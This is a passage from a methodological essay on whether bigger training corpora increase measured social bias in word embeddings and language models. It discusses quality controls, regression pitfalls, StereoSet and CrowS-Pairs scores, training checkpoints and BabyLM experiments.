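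The training settings don't explain the gap either. Spinde and colleagues used a context of eight words on each side instead of five, and ten passes through the text instead of five, but such changes would not normally reduce a correlation from 0.6 to zero. A mistake in preparing the text, training the vectors or scoring them is a more likely explanation. The study is still good evidence that bad vectors can hide bias, but it doesn't show that a small corpus made them bad.

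### Setting a minimum score

The simplest control is to choose a benchmark and a minimum score in advance, then ignore the bias scores of any embedding that falls below that minimum. In the news study, a minimum of 0.1 would have excluded the word2vec results and kept everything else.

Few cases are that clear. The Arabic news embeddings scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on their sentence benchmark, with no obvious cutoff. A suitable cutoff also depends on the benchmark and the language. Skip-gram vectors trained on text8, for example, scored 0.59 on MEN but only 0.33 on SimLex-999. It is safer to repeat the analysis with several cutoffs and check whether the conclusion changes.

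A small corpus can also inflate benchmark scores. As *What the Vec?* describes, researchers normally leave out word pairs when the embedding lacks either word. A small corpus lacks many of the rarer words, so the pairs that remain are easier. Using only pairs whose words occur in every corpus makes the scores comparable.

Vectors that pass a general test may still be poor for the words in the bias test. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues report that their Simple English Wikipedia vectors solved about 35 percent of analogies, which they considered below the state of the art but enough to show that the vectors had captured meaning. The same vectors scored only 0.11 on the bias test for instruments and weapons.

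A minimum benchmark score also doesn't control for differences in quality above it. If embeddings from a small corpus score 0.45 and those from a large one score 0.65, both may pass, but the large corpus's better vectors could still explain its higher bias score.

### Matching embeddings on quality

Matching controls for those differences by comparing embeddings from small and large corpora only when their benchmark scores are equal, as with the six Arabic embeddings that scored 0.37 or 0.38. If the embeddings from larger corpora still have higher bias scores, vector quality is a less likely explanation.

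Embeddings with closely matched benchmark scores are hard to find when their training corpora differ greatly in size. In Sahlgren and Lenci's experiment, skip-gram's MEN score nearly doubled when the corpus grew from 10 million to 100 million words. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to close a gap that wide, so a researcher would have to change something else to match the scores.

One way to match benchmark scores is to remove text from the higher-scoring corpus. To compare gender bias in HuffPost and Breitbart, for example, a researcher could delete random HuffPost articles until its WordSim353 score fell from 0.65 to Breitbart's 0.57. This is reasonable for comparing two kinds of text, because the remaining articles would be just as stereotyped on average. But it doesn't work for studying corpus size, because it removes the difference in size along with the difference in quality.

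Another option is to weaken the larger corpus's vectors by training them for fewer passes or with fewer dimensions. But these settings can change the bias score directly, as Mirzaev and colleagues found with vector dimension.

Using a different algorithm for each corpus is even riskier. On the neutral news articles, the frequency-agnostic vectors and fine-tuned BERT both scored 0.46 on MEN. Their gender bias scores were 0.61 and 0.04, and their religious bias scores were 0.80 and 1.24. The text and the benchmark score were the same, so the algorithm alone can produce differences as large as those researchers attribute to corpus size.

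### Putting quality into a regression

With enough embeddings, a regression can use all of them instead of only the matched ones:

$$\text{bias} = a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens}) + c \cdot \text{quality} + \text{error}$$

Here b is the rise in the bias score for each tenfold increase in corpus size with the benchmark score held constant, and c is the rise for each additional benchmark point with corpus size held constant. The size explanation predicts a positive b, while the quality explanation predicts a positive c and a b near zero.

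This works poorly if quality rises almost in step with size. In Sahlgren and Lenci's four skip-gram samples, the correlation between the logarithm of corpus size and the MEN score is 0.99. A correlation of r between the two predictors multiplies the standard error of b by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

which comes to about 8. The regression would need 64 times as many embeddings to estimate b as precisely as it could if size and quality were unrelated.

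More embeddings would not solve a second problem, which is that a benchmark measures quality with error. Suppose that bias depends only on quality, so the true b is zero. Let λ be the benchmark's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects real differences in quality. The regression will still credit size itself with a share of its relation to bias equal to

$$\frac{1 - \lambda}{1 - \lambda r^2}$$

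If quality alone explains bias, and a benchmark measures quality with a reliability of 0.8, controlling for the benchmark still leaves 57 percent of size's apparent effect when size and true quality correlate at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, it leaves 93 percent. A regression could therefore seem to confirm the size explanation even when the quality explanation was entirely correct. Combining several benchmarks would reduce the measurement error, and researchers who know a benchmark's reliability can correct for it.

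Leaving out embedding quality can also mislead. In *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, Napp (2023) compared pretrained fastText vectors from 82 Wikipedia language editions and from Common Crawl text in 75 languages, using a measure that combined stereotypes about career, maths and science. Across 63 languages, each matched to the country that contributes most to its Wikipedia, stereotypes were stronger where the country was more individualistic (correlation of 0.67) or richer (0.54).

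Napp controls for continent, language family and how strongly the language marks gender, but not for vector quality. Richer countries probably produce more online text per speaker, which would give their languages better vectors. Napp acknowledges that economic development affects the volume of text and could influence the measure, but says the direction is unclear. If vector quality is the explanation, however, less text should give weaker stereotypes.

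The comparison between the United States and Bangladesh illustrates the difficulty. In the English web text, nearly all the career words lie closer to male terms and nearly all the family words closer to female ones. In the Bengali text, both kinds of word are close to balanced, which could result from equal treatment of men and women or from poor vectors. The three stereotypes also tend to be strong in the same languages, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.75 on Wikipedia. Differences in vector quality between languages could produce these correlations too.

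Some of Napp's checks count against this alternative. The relation also held among OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and when Napp used effect sizes instead of raw gaps. But the amount of text varies widely within the OECD too, and low quality can reduce effect sizes. Adding a non-social score for each language to the regression would be a more direct check.

### Using a non-social test as a baseline

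A non-social test can serve as a baseline because it uses the same formula as the bias test, so noise should affect both. Researchers can run both tests on embeddings trained on the small and the large corpus, then subtract the rise in the non-social score from the rise in the social score. The difference should be near zero if better vectors caused both rises, and positive if the extra text also added stereotypes.

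Subtracting the change in the control score from the change in the bias score assumes that the two tests are equally sensitive to noise, and often they are not. Between Simple English Wikipedia and the *New York Times* corpus, the science and arts score, which measures bias, rose by 0.18, and the instruments and weapons score, the control, rose by 1.21. The subtraction gives −1.03, which would mean that stereotyping fell sharply, although the bias score rose.

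Researchers also have to treat the non-social test as a baseline. Lauscher and Glavaš noticed the low Turkish and Croatian scores on the instruments and weapons test, but they called the association it measures a universally accepted bias and did not consider that weak vectors might explain the scores.

A better baseline for a gender test would use the same male and female terms as that test, so that an error in the vector for *she* would affect both. Its target words could be male or female by definition, such as *king* and *monk* against *queen* and *nun*, and should be about as common as those in the gender test. However, definitional words may give scores close to 2, where noise has less effect, so the baseline might still work in vectors too poor to show a stereotype.

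### Growing samples from one corpus

The most informative design draws samples of increasing size from a single corpus, because the type of text then stays the same. It could work as follows:

1. Draw random documents from a large corpus until they contain, say, 5 million tokens. Add more random documents to reach 15 million, then 50 million and 150 million.
2. Repeat this with several separate draws, and train each embedding with a new random seed.
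3. Keep only the test words and benchmark pairs that occur in all the samples.
4. Run the same benchmark, social tests and non-social tests on every embedding.

Sahlgren and Lenci used this kind of design to study vector quality, but they took every sample from the start of their corpus. The beginning of a web crawl may come from different sites than the rest, so sampling documents at random would be better. With 25 runs at each of four sizes, the experiment would need 100 embeddings, which is feasible given that Du and colleagues trained 192.

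The original corpus must be much larger than the largest sample. Otherwise the largest samples will share most of their documents, and the variation between them will understate the real uncertainty. If there isn't enough text, bootstrapping is the alternative.

Dropping words that are missing from the smallest samples makes the comparison fair, but it limits the conclusion to relatively common words. If a larger corpus mainly adds stereotypes about rare occupations or names, this design will miss them.

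Random sampling also doesn't remove the distortion from word frequency, because every word occurs more often as the sample grows. Shuffling each sample, as Valentini and colleagues did with Wikipedia, would show how much the score changes with frequency alone.

The samples still don't separate size from quality, since larger ones will have better vectors. One could vary quality within each size, for example by saving the vectors after one, two, five and ten passes through the text, and then plot the bias score against the benchmark score with a separate line for each sample size. The lines should roughly coincide if bias depends on quality, but be higher for larger samples if it depends on size itself. The weakness of this test is that vectors from too few passes may have different errors from vectors trained on too little text, even when their benchmark scores match.

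### What it means to hold quality constant

Matching and regression share a deeper difficulty, because vector quality is one of the steps by which corpus size affects bias rather than a separate influence. More text produces better vectors, and better vectors produce higher bias scores.

In the regression above, let g be the rise in the benchmark score for each tenfold increase in text. The total effect of that increase on the bias score is then

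$$b + c \cdot g$$

Suppose that ten times as much text raises the benchmark score by 0.2, that each point on the benchmark adds 2 to the bias score, and that the extra text adds 0.1 to the bias score in some other way. The bias score then rises by 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5, but a study that controls for the benchmark score would report a rise of only 0.1.

A researcher who wants to know whether longer runs of a newspaper contain more stereotyped writing needs the 0.1, because the other 0.4 comes from measuring the same writing more accurately. A company choosing between two embeddings for its software needs the full 0.5, because maths words do lie closer to male terms in the larger corpus's vectors, and the software will use those vectors whatever the reason.

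Holding quality constant can also introduce a new bias, called collider bias, when the corpora contain different types of text. Suppose a small corpus and a large one have the same benchmark score. The small one may have reached that score because it consists of encyclopedia articles, which cover many subjects clearly. The large one may have needed all its text because it consists of tweets, which are short and full of unusual spellings. A difference in social bias between them could then come from the type of text. This can happen even if size and text type were unrelated before matching on quality. Taking all the samples from one corpus avoids the problem.

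### Benchmarks do not test the right words

Similarity benchmarks test general vocabulary, not the words in a bias test. Spliethöver and colleagues repeated their benchmarks using only pairs that included one of the 100 least common words, and the results were similar. This is reassuring about rare words in general, but those pairs don't test the words in the WEAT lists either. The researchers also say that the relation between the benchmarks and bias measures is not fully clear.

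Different benchmarks don't always rank embeddings in the same order. On text8, *Contextual Skipgram* reports WordSim353 scores of 0.69 for skip-gram and 0.64 for fastText, but fastText is slightly ahead on MEN, at 0.60 to 0.59. Two embeddings that match on one benchmark may therefore differ on another.

A benchmark could instead test the dimension that the bias score uses. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, gave each of 4,671 English words a gender score based on its similarity to eight female and eight male terms. They compared these scores with people's ratings of how feminine or masculine the words were. The correlation was 0.63 for vectors trained on film and television subtitles and 0.59 for vectors trained on Wikipedia.

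This is good evidence that both embeddings capture gender associations, but the test has a drawback as a control for quality because people's ratings include their stereotypes. If people rate *nurse* as feminine, an embedding trained on text that associates nurses equally with men and women will get a lower score, even if its vectors are excellent. Holding that score constant would remove some of the stereotype the researcher wants to measure. Using only words that are gendered by definition would mostly avoid this, but it would be a weak test of the quality of the vectors for *algebra* or *symphony*.

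A small benchmark made for the purpose would be better. People could rate the similarity of pairs such as *algebra* and *geometry*, *algebra* and *poetry*, or *poetry* and *novel*, none of which involves gender. The correlation between these ratings and the vectors' cosines would show how well the embedding represents the target words. The male and female terms would need separate pairs.

### From bias scores to applications

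Even a well-controlled rise in a WEAT score does not show that software using the vectors will treat people less fairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this connection in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained skip-gram and fastText vectors in English and Spanish, then made them more or less biased. They did this either by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart.

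They used the vectors in coreference resolution systems and hate speech detectors. A coreference resolution system works out which person a pronoun refers to, and is biased if it does better when *he* refers to a doctor than when *she* does. A hate speech detector is biased if it works better for tweets about one group than for tweets about another.

WEAT scores had no consistent relation to bias in these systems. There was a moderate positive correlation for English coreference with skip-gram, but none with fastText. There was no overall relation for English hate speech, and no positive one in Spanish. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to measure bias in the application itself. They still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts, which is what most studies of corpus size use it for.

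Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two measures had been testing different stereotypes. The coreference test was about jobs, whereas the WEATs compared career with family, maths with arts, and science with arts. They repeated the experiment in English with 45 embeddings for each comparison, and added WEATs whose words came from the application's own test data. The table gives the range of correlations for gender bias:

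| WEAT words | Coreference, skip-gram | Coreference, fastText | Hate speech, skip-gram | Hate speech, fastText |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the application's test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Standard lists | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted bias in coreference very well. For hate speech, the correlations were weak with either set of words. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends directly on how close a job title is to a pronoun in the embedding space, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Even in coreference, a system with a WEAT score of zero was still unfair, with overall accuracy (F1) about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences than on counter-stereotyped ones.

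The strong correlations may also overstate how well WEAT would work for comparing corpora. Katô and Miyao created the differences in bias by changing how the job and gender words related to each other, then measured those same words. Embeddings from small and large corpora differ in many other ways, including general vector quality, which can affect how well a system works for everyone. Neither study varied corpus size. Testing whether more training text makes an application less fair would require building the application with vectors from each size of corpus and comparing its errors for different groups.

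## The same question in language models: bias tracked during training

A language model's word vectors change with the sentence, unlike those of a static embedding, and the model uses them to predict text. It can therefore assign a probability to a whole sentence. Two widely used bias benchmarks compare these probabilities instead of cosines.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) collected 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, for example that old people can't learn new tricks. The other typically swaps in an advantaged group, here young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. Later work such as *BLOOM* (2022) uses a revised version because of doubts about the validity of some of the original pairs.

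The second benchmark, *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), adds a meaningless option. For example, in a sentence saying that girls are more ___ than boys, the blank can be *soft* (the stereotype), *determined* (the opposite) or *fish* (the meaningless option).

On both benchmarks, a competent model with no stereotypes would score 50 percent, but so would a model that has learned nothing and chooses at random. A score near 50 is therefore as ambiguous as a WEAT score near zero from a small corpus.

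### StereoSet's combined score

The meaningless option gives StereoSet a built-in measure of quality. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. Nadeem and colleagues combine them as

$$\text{icat} = \text{lms} \times \frac{\min(\text{ss},\ 100 - \text{ss})}{50}$$

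A perfect, unbiased model scores 100, a random one 50, and one that always chooses the stereotype 0. The table shows six of the nine models they tested:

| Model | Training text (GB) | lms | ss | icat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 16 | 85.4 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-2 | 40 | 83.6 | 56.4 | 73.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 40 | 88.3 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| XLNet-base | 158 | 67.7 | 54.1 | 62.1 |
| XLNet-large | 158 | 78.2 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
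| RoBERTa-base | 160 | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 |

The combined score keeps a model with poor language ability from looking ideal, but it doesn't show why a model scored badly. A model with a perfect lms that chooses the stereotype 75 percent of the time scores 50, the same as random guessing. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that counts how often the model picks each of the three options and runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. On this scale, random guessing would score 0.33, better than the 0.50 for the competent but biased model.

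For questions about corpus size, the language modeling score (lms) and the stereotype score (ss) are more useful separately. Across the nine models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.91, so better language models tend to have stronger stereotypes. But XLNet and RoBERTa, which were trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, have lower stereotype scores. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more training text increases bias, because the models also differ in design and type of text.

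A simple calculation shows how much guessing could matter. Suppose a model has learned a share k of the test items and guesses on the rest. If t is its stereotype score on the items it has learned, then

$$\text{lms} = 50 + 50k, \qquad \text{ss} = 50 + k\,(t - 50)$$

BERT-base has a k of 0.71 and XLNet-base has a k of 0.35, but their t values are nearly equal, at 61.7 and 61.6. The 4-point gap between their stereotype scores could come entirely from XLNet guessing more often. The same correction leaves RoBERTa-base at 51.4, so guessing can't explain every low score. The lms is an imperfect measure of quality, since RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many other language tasks.

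### One model, from its first step to its last

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) for bias. Most come from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of openly released language models. Comparing checkpoints of the same model avoids the design differences that complicate the StereoSet comparison.

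The table follows OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The score here is the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct word. ARC is a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25 percent.

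| Training steps | Tokens seen (billions) | CrowS-Pairs (%) | LAMBADA | ARC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 46.1 | 0.00 | 23.7 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 54.9 | 0.07 | 25.5 |
| 40,000 | 84 | 58.4 | 0.13 | 28.1 |
| 130,000 | 273 | 58.1 | 0.15 | 32.0 |
| 510,000 | 1,070 | 58.6 | 0.19 | 33.0 |
| 1,140,000 | 2,391 | 59.3 | 0.19 | 35.8 |
| 1,907,359 | 4,001 | 59.7 | 0.21 | 37.0 |

The first 130,000 steps, about 7 percent of pre-training, account for 88 percent of the rise in bias. Bias rose only 1.6 points over the remaining 3.7 trillion tokens. Later training stages made little difference, and the finished instruction-following model also scores 59.7.

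Bias and language ability rose together. Over the first ten checkpoints, LAMBADA scores had a correlation of 0.96 with CrowS-Pairs scores and 0.91 with StereoSet scores. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they seem, because any two skills that a model picks up early will have similar curves.

The timing fits the quality explanation better than the size explanation, because the bias score mostly levelled off once the model had become reasonably competent. If more text always meant more bias, the score should have kept climbing as the model read fifteen times as much. The average CrowS-Pairs score did rise slowly, from 57.9 percent between 84 and 336 billion tokens to 59.4 percent after 2.2 trillion. Language ability was still improving too, so this rise doesn't favour either explanation.

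Stereotypes may have kept getting stronger during the plateau, because CrowS-Pairs counts how often the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, not how much higher. If the split between two sentences went from 60–40 to 90–10, the score would stay the same. Tracking the average difference in log probability between paired sentences at every checkpoint would show whether the stereotypes were still getting stronger.

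A comparison with Pythia 1B helps separate the effect of the amount of training text from the effect of the model's ability. After about 300 billion tokens, Pythia had a LAMBADA score of 0.126 and a bias score of 55.9 percent. OLMo had the same LAMBADA score after only 63 billion tokens, when its bias score was 56.9 percent. At the same level of ability, Pythia was no more biased than OLMo, although it had been trained on almost five times as much text. However, this is a single, imperfect comparison because the two models were trained on different corpora.

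### An untrained model doesn't score exactly 50

The untrained OLMo model scores 46.1 percent overall, but its scores for some types of stereotype are much further from 50:

| Stereotype | Sentence pairs | Untrained (%) | After 21 billion tokens (%) | End of pre-training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 111 | 20.7 | 34.2 | 43.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28.0 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 47.4 | 67.9 | 71.1 |
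| Race | 508 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9 | 59.7 | 64.7 |

The scoring method is a likely cause. Yahia and colleagues divide each sentence's log probability by its length in bytes, which is roughly its number of letters. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so if two sentences have the same number of tokens, the one with more letters gets the better score. This would favour the non-stereotyped sentence in many religion pairs, because *Christian* is longer than *Muslim* or *Jew*, and the stereotyped sentence in many gender pairs, because *women* is longer than *men*.

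The untrained score is therefore a better baseline than 50 for measuring what the model has learned. From that baseline, the religion score rose by 22.5 points, though it never reached 50, while the gender score rose by only 7.8.

Word frequency may distort the earliest scores as well. In Pythia 1B, the race score fell from 43.9 percent to 26.2 percent in the first 64 steps, then recovered. At that stage the model could hardly predict any words from context. It had probably learned little more than which words are common, so it would have assigned higher probabilities to sentences with the more common group names.

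### The link to the training text

Yahia and colleagues also checked whether the model's preferences came from its training text. For each test item, they used PMI, the count-based measure from the section on word frequency, to see whether the group's name occurs more often near the stereotyped word or its opposite. They counted pairs of words up to 40 places apart in samples of the training corpora. They correlated the difference between the two PMI scores with the model's choices, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

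Before training, the models' stereotypes had no positive correlation with associations in the text. From step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, the correlation was consistently significant for OLMo and Pythia on both benchmarks. In OLMo, both the correlation and the bias score rose sharply and then stayed fairly stable. So the models' stereotypes come to match these associations as the models learn to use context. More text of the same kind would leave the associations about equally strong, which would explain why the bias score levels off.

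### Ten seeds and 25 kinds of text

To see how much chance matters, Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, all trained on the same corpus but with different random seeds for the starting weights and the order of the text. Their final scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 percent on CrowS-Pairs (standard deviation 1.2 points) and from 56.6 to 59.5 on StereoSet (standard deviation 0.8).

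With that much variation, two single runs would need to differ by about 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs before chance became an unlikely explanation. Scores for individual types of stereotype are even less reliable. Scores for physical appearance differed by up to 19 points between seeds, but this type has only 72 sentence pairs, so a 19-point difference represents just 14 pairs.

The average CrowS-Pairs score of 51.3 also shows how an overall score can mislead. It looks almost neutral, but it includes scores of 38 percent for religion and 72 percent for disability.

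Another comparison varied the training text but kept its amount constant, using 25 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If random seeds affect scores as much in these models as in the smaller Pythia models, they would account for nearly half of the variance.

Some of the 25 corpora were filtered versions of others. One filter used a classifier that picks out high-quality documents, and another used a classifier that picks out educational ones:

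| Training text | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon+CC (web text) | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| Best 20% by quality | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| Best 10% by quality | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline (web text) | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Best 20% by quality | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Best 10% by quality | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| Most educational 10% | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| Most educational 3% | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Keeping only the best 10 percent of each corpus raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for Falcon+CC but lowered it by 1.9 for DCLM-Baseline. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends on the corpus. But a different seed could easily produce a fall that size, and the fall disappears when the filter keeps 20 percent. StereoSet scores rose for both corpora.

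The educational filter had a clearer effect, lowering the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.2 points when it kept only 3 percent of DCLM-Baseline. Since every model read the same number of tokens, the difference must come from the kind of text.

Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, found that text selection has a similar influence in models that match images with captions. Across 131 models, the choice of training dataset predicted bias better than any other factor they examined. Datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce more bias. This fits the quality explanation, though filtering also changes what the data contain.

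### Larger models and the same text

In an earlier study, *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the model instead. They trained BERT in four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, each for 8,000 steps on Wikipedia, Common Crawl or both.

Gender bias was measured by how much each of 28 job titles changed the model's relative probabilities for *he* and *she*. As models got larger, this bias grew slightly in those trained on Wikipedia but seemed to shrink in those trained on Common Crawl. A second measure was how negative the model's words were when it completed sentences about some 50 social groups. Negativity generally rose with model size and was highest for Common Crawl.

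The texts differ in the same way. *Professor* and *teacher* occur with male pronouns more often in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl, and Common Crawl is more negative about nearly every group. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up such features of the text. If so, a more competent model matches its text more closely, which can lower its bias score if the text is less stereotyped than the smaller model's output.

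They also tracked negativity every 900 steps. It did not rise during training in the Wikipedia models, but the first measurement came after 900 steps, so the models may already have learned whatever negative associations the text contained.

Two later studies suggest that the effect of model size depends on how researchers measure bias. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that openly expressed stereotypes nearly vanish in the largest models, scoring 0.03 at 405 billion parameters, while implicit ones grow to 0.72. Training data and model size increased together in that comparison, so it doesn't separate their effects. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that models show much more bias when they must choose between two people than when they judge one at a time. Across 19 models, the bias in forced choices grew with model size.

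### Low bias from models that can't answer

The quality problem is even more visible in tests that require an answer. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions in which one answer fits a stereotype, one goes against it and one is "unknown". Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favoured particular answer letters, whatever the question. Stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, so choosing by letter can produce a bias score near zero. The same models showed clear bias on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

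*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) found a related problem in compressed models, which store their parameters with less precision. Of 50 compressed versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In the most extreme case, biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points and wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16.0, while accuracy hardly changed. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem, so a quality check has to test for the specific way a weak model can avoid biased answers, in this case by wrongly answering "unknown".

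### Tokens seen are not corpus size

A checkpoint trained on 21 billion tokens so far differs from a model fully trained on a corpus of 21 billion. The checkpoint comes from an unfinished run and has had fewer updates than the final model. With a small corpus, training can repeat the same text many times, so the model can get as many updates as one trained on a large corpus. The OLMo curve therefore combines the effects of the amount of different text and the amount of training.

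The difference can be large. After 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens, an early OLMo run still had a LAMBADA score of zero to four decimal places and a CrowS-Pairs score of 44.3 percent. Sahlgren and Lenci's skip-gram vectors were already good after 1 billion words. These figures don't show how much text a language model would need if it were trained on the same text repeatedly.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. BabyLMs are language models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The best ones match the original BERT in both performance and bias, although BERT's corpus, at about 3 billion tokens, is about 30 times as large.

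One BabyLM, LTG-BERT, was trained for 1,500 passes over its 100 million words. A version of the same design trained for only 20 passes was less capable. Performance and bias correlated at 0.83 across nine BabyLMs, compared with 0.75 across 16 standard models. All nine were trained on about the same amount of text, so corpus size can't explain why some were more biased than others. Differences in competence could explain it, though the models also differed in design.

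Trhlik and colleagues then changed the corpus and retrained the cheaper version. In one experiment, they duplicated random sentences until the corpus was about 59 percent larger. Bias fell slightly, which supports the argument that repeating the same text adds no stereotypes. In another, they removed all toxic sentences, about 3 percent of the corpus, and bias fell significantly. Removing the same number of other sentences lowered performance equally but did not lower bias as much. The content of the text therefore affects bias independently of the amount of text and the model's general performance.

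None of these experiments varies the amount of distinct text while keeping the type of text and the model fixed. In 2020, Nadeem and colleagues proposed training one model on increasing amounts of text, but lacked the computing power. BabyLMs would make this practical, since one run takes just over 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Researchers could use the growing-samples design from the previous section, training the same model for the same number of steps on 10, 30 and 100 million words. With 25 runs per size, the experiment would take about as much computing time as training five BERT models.
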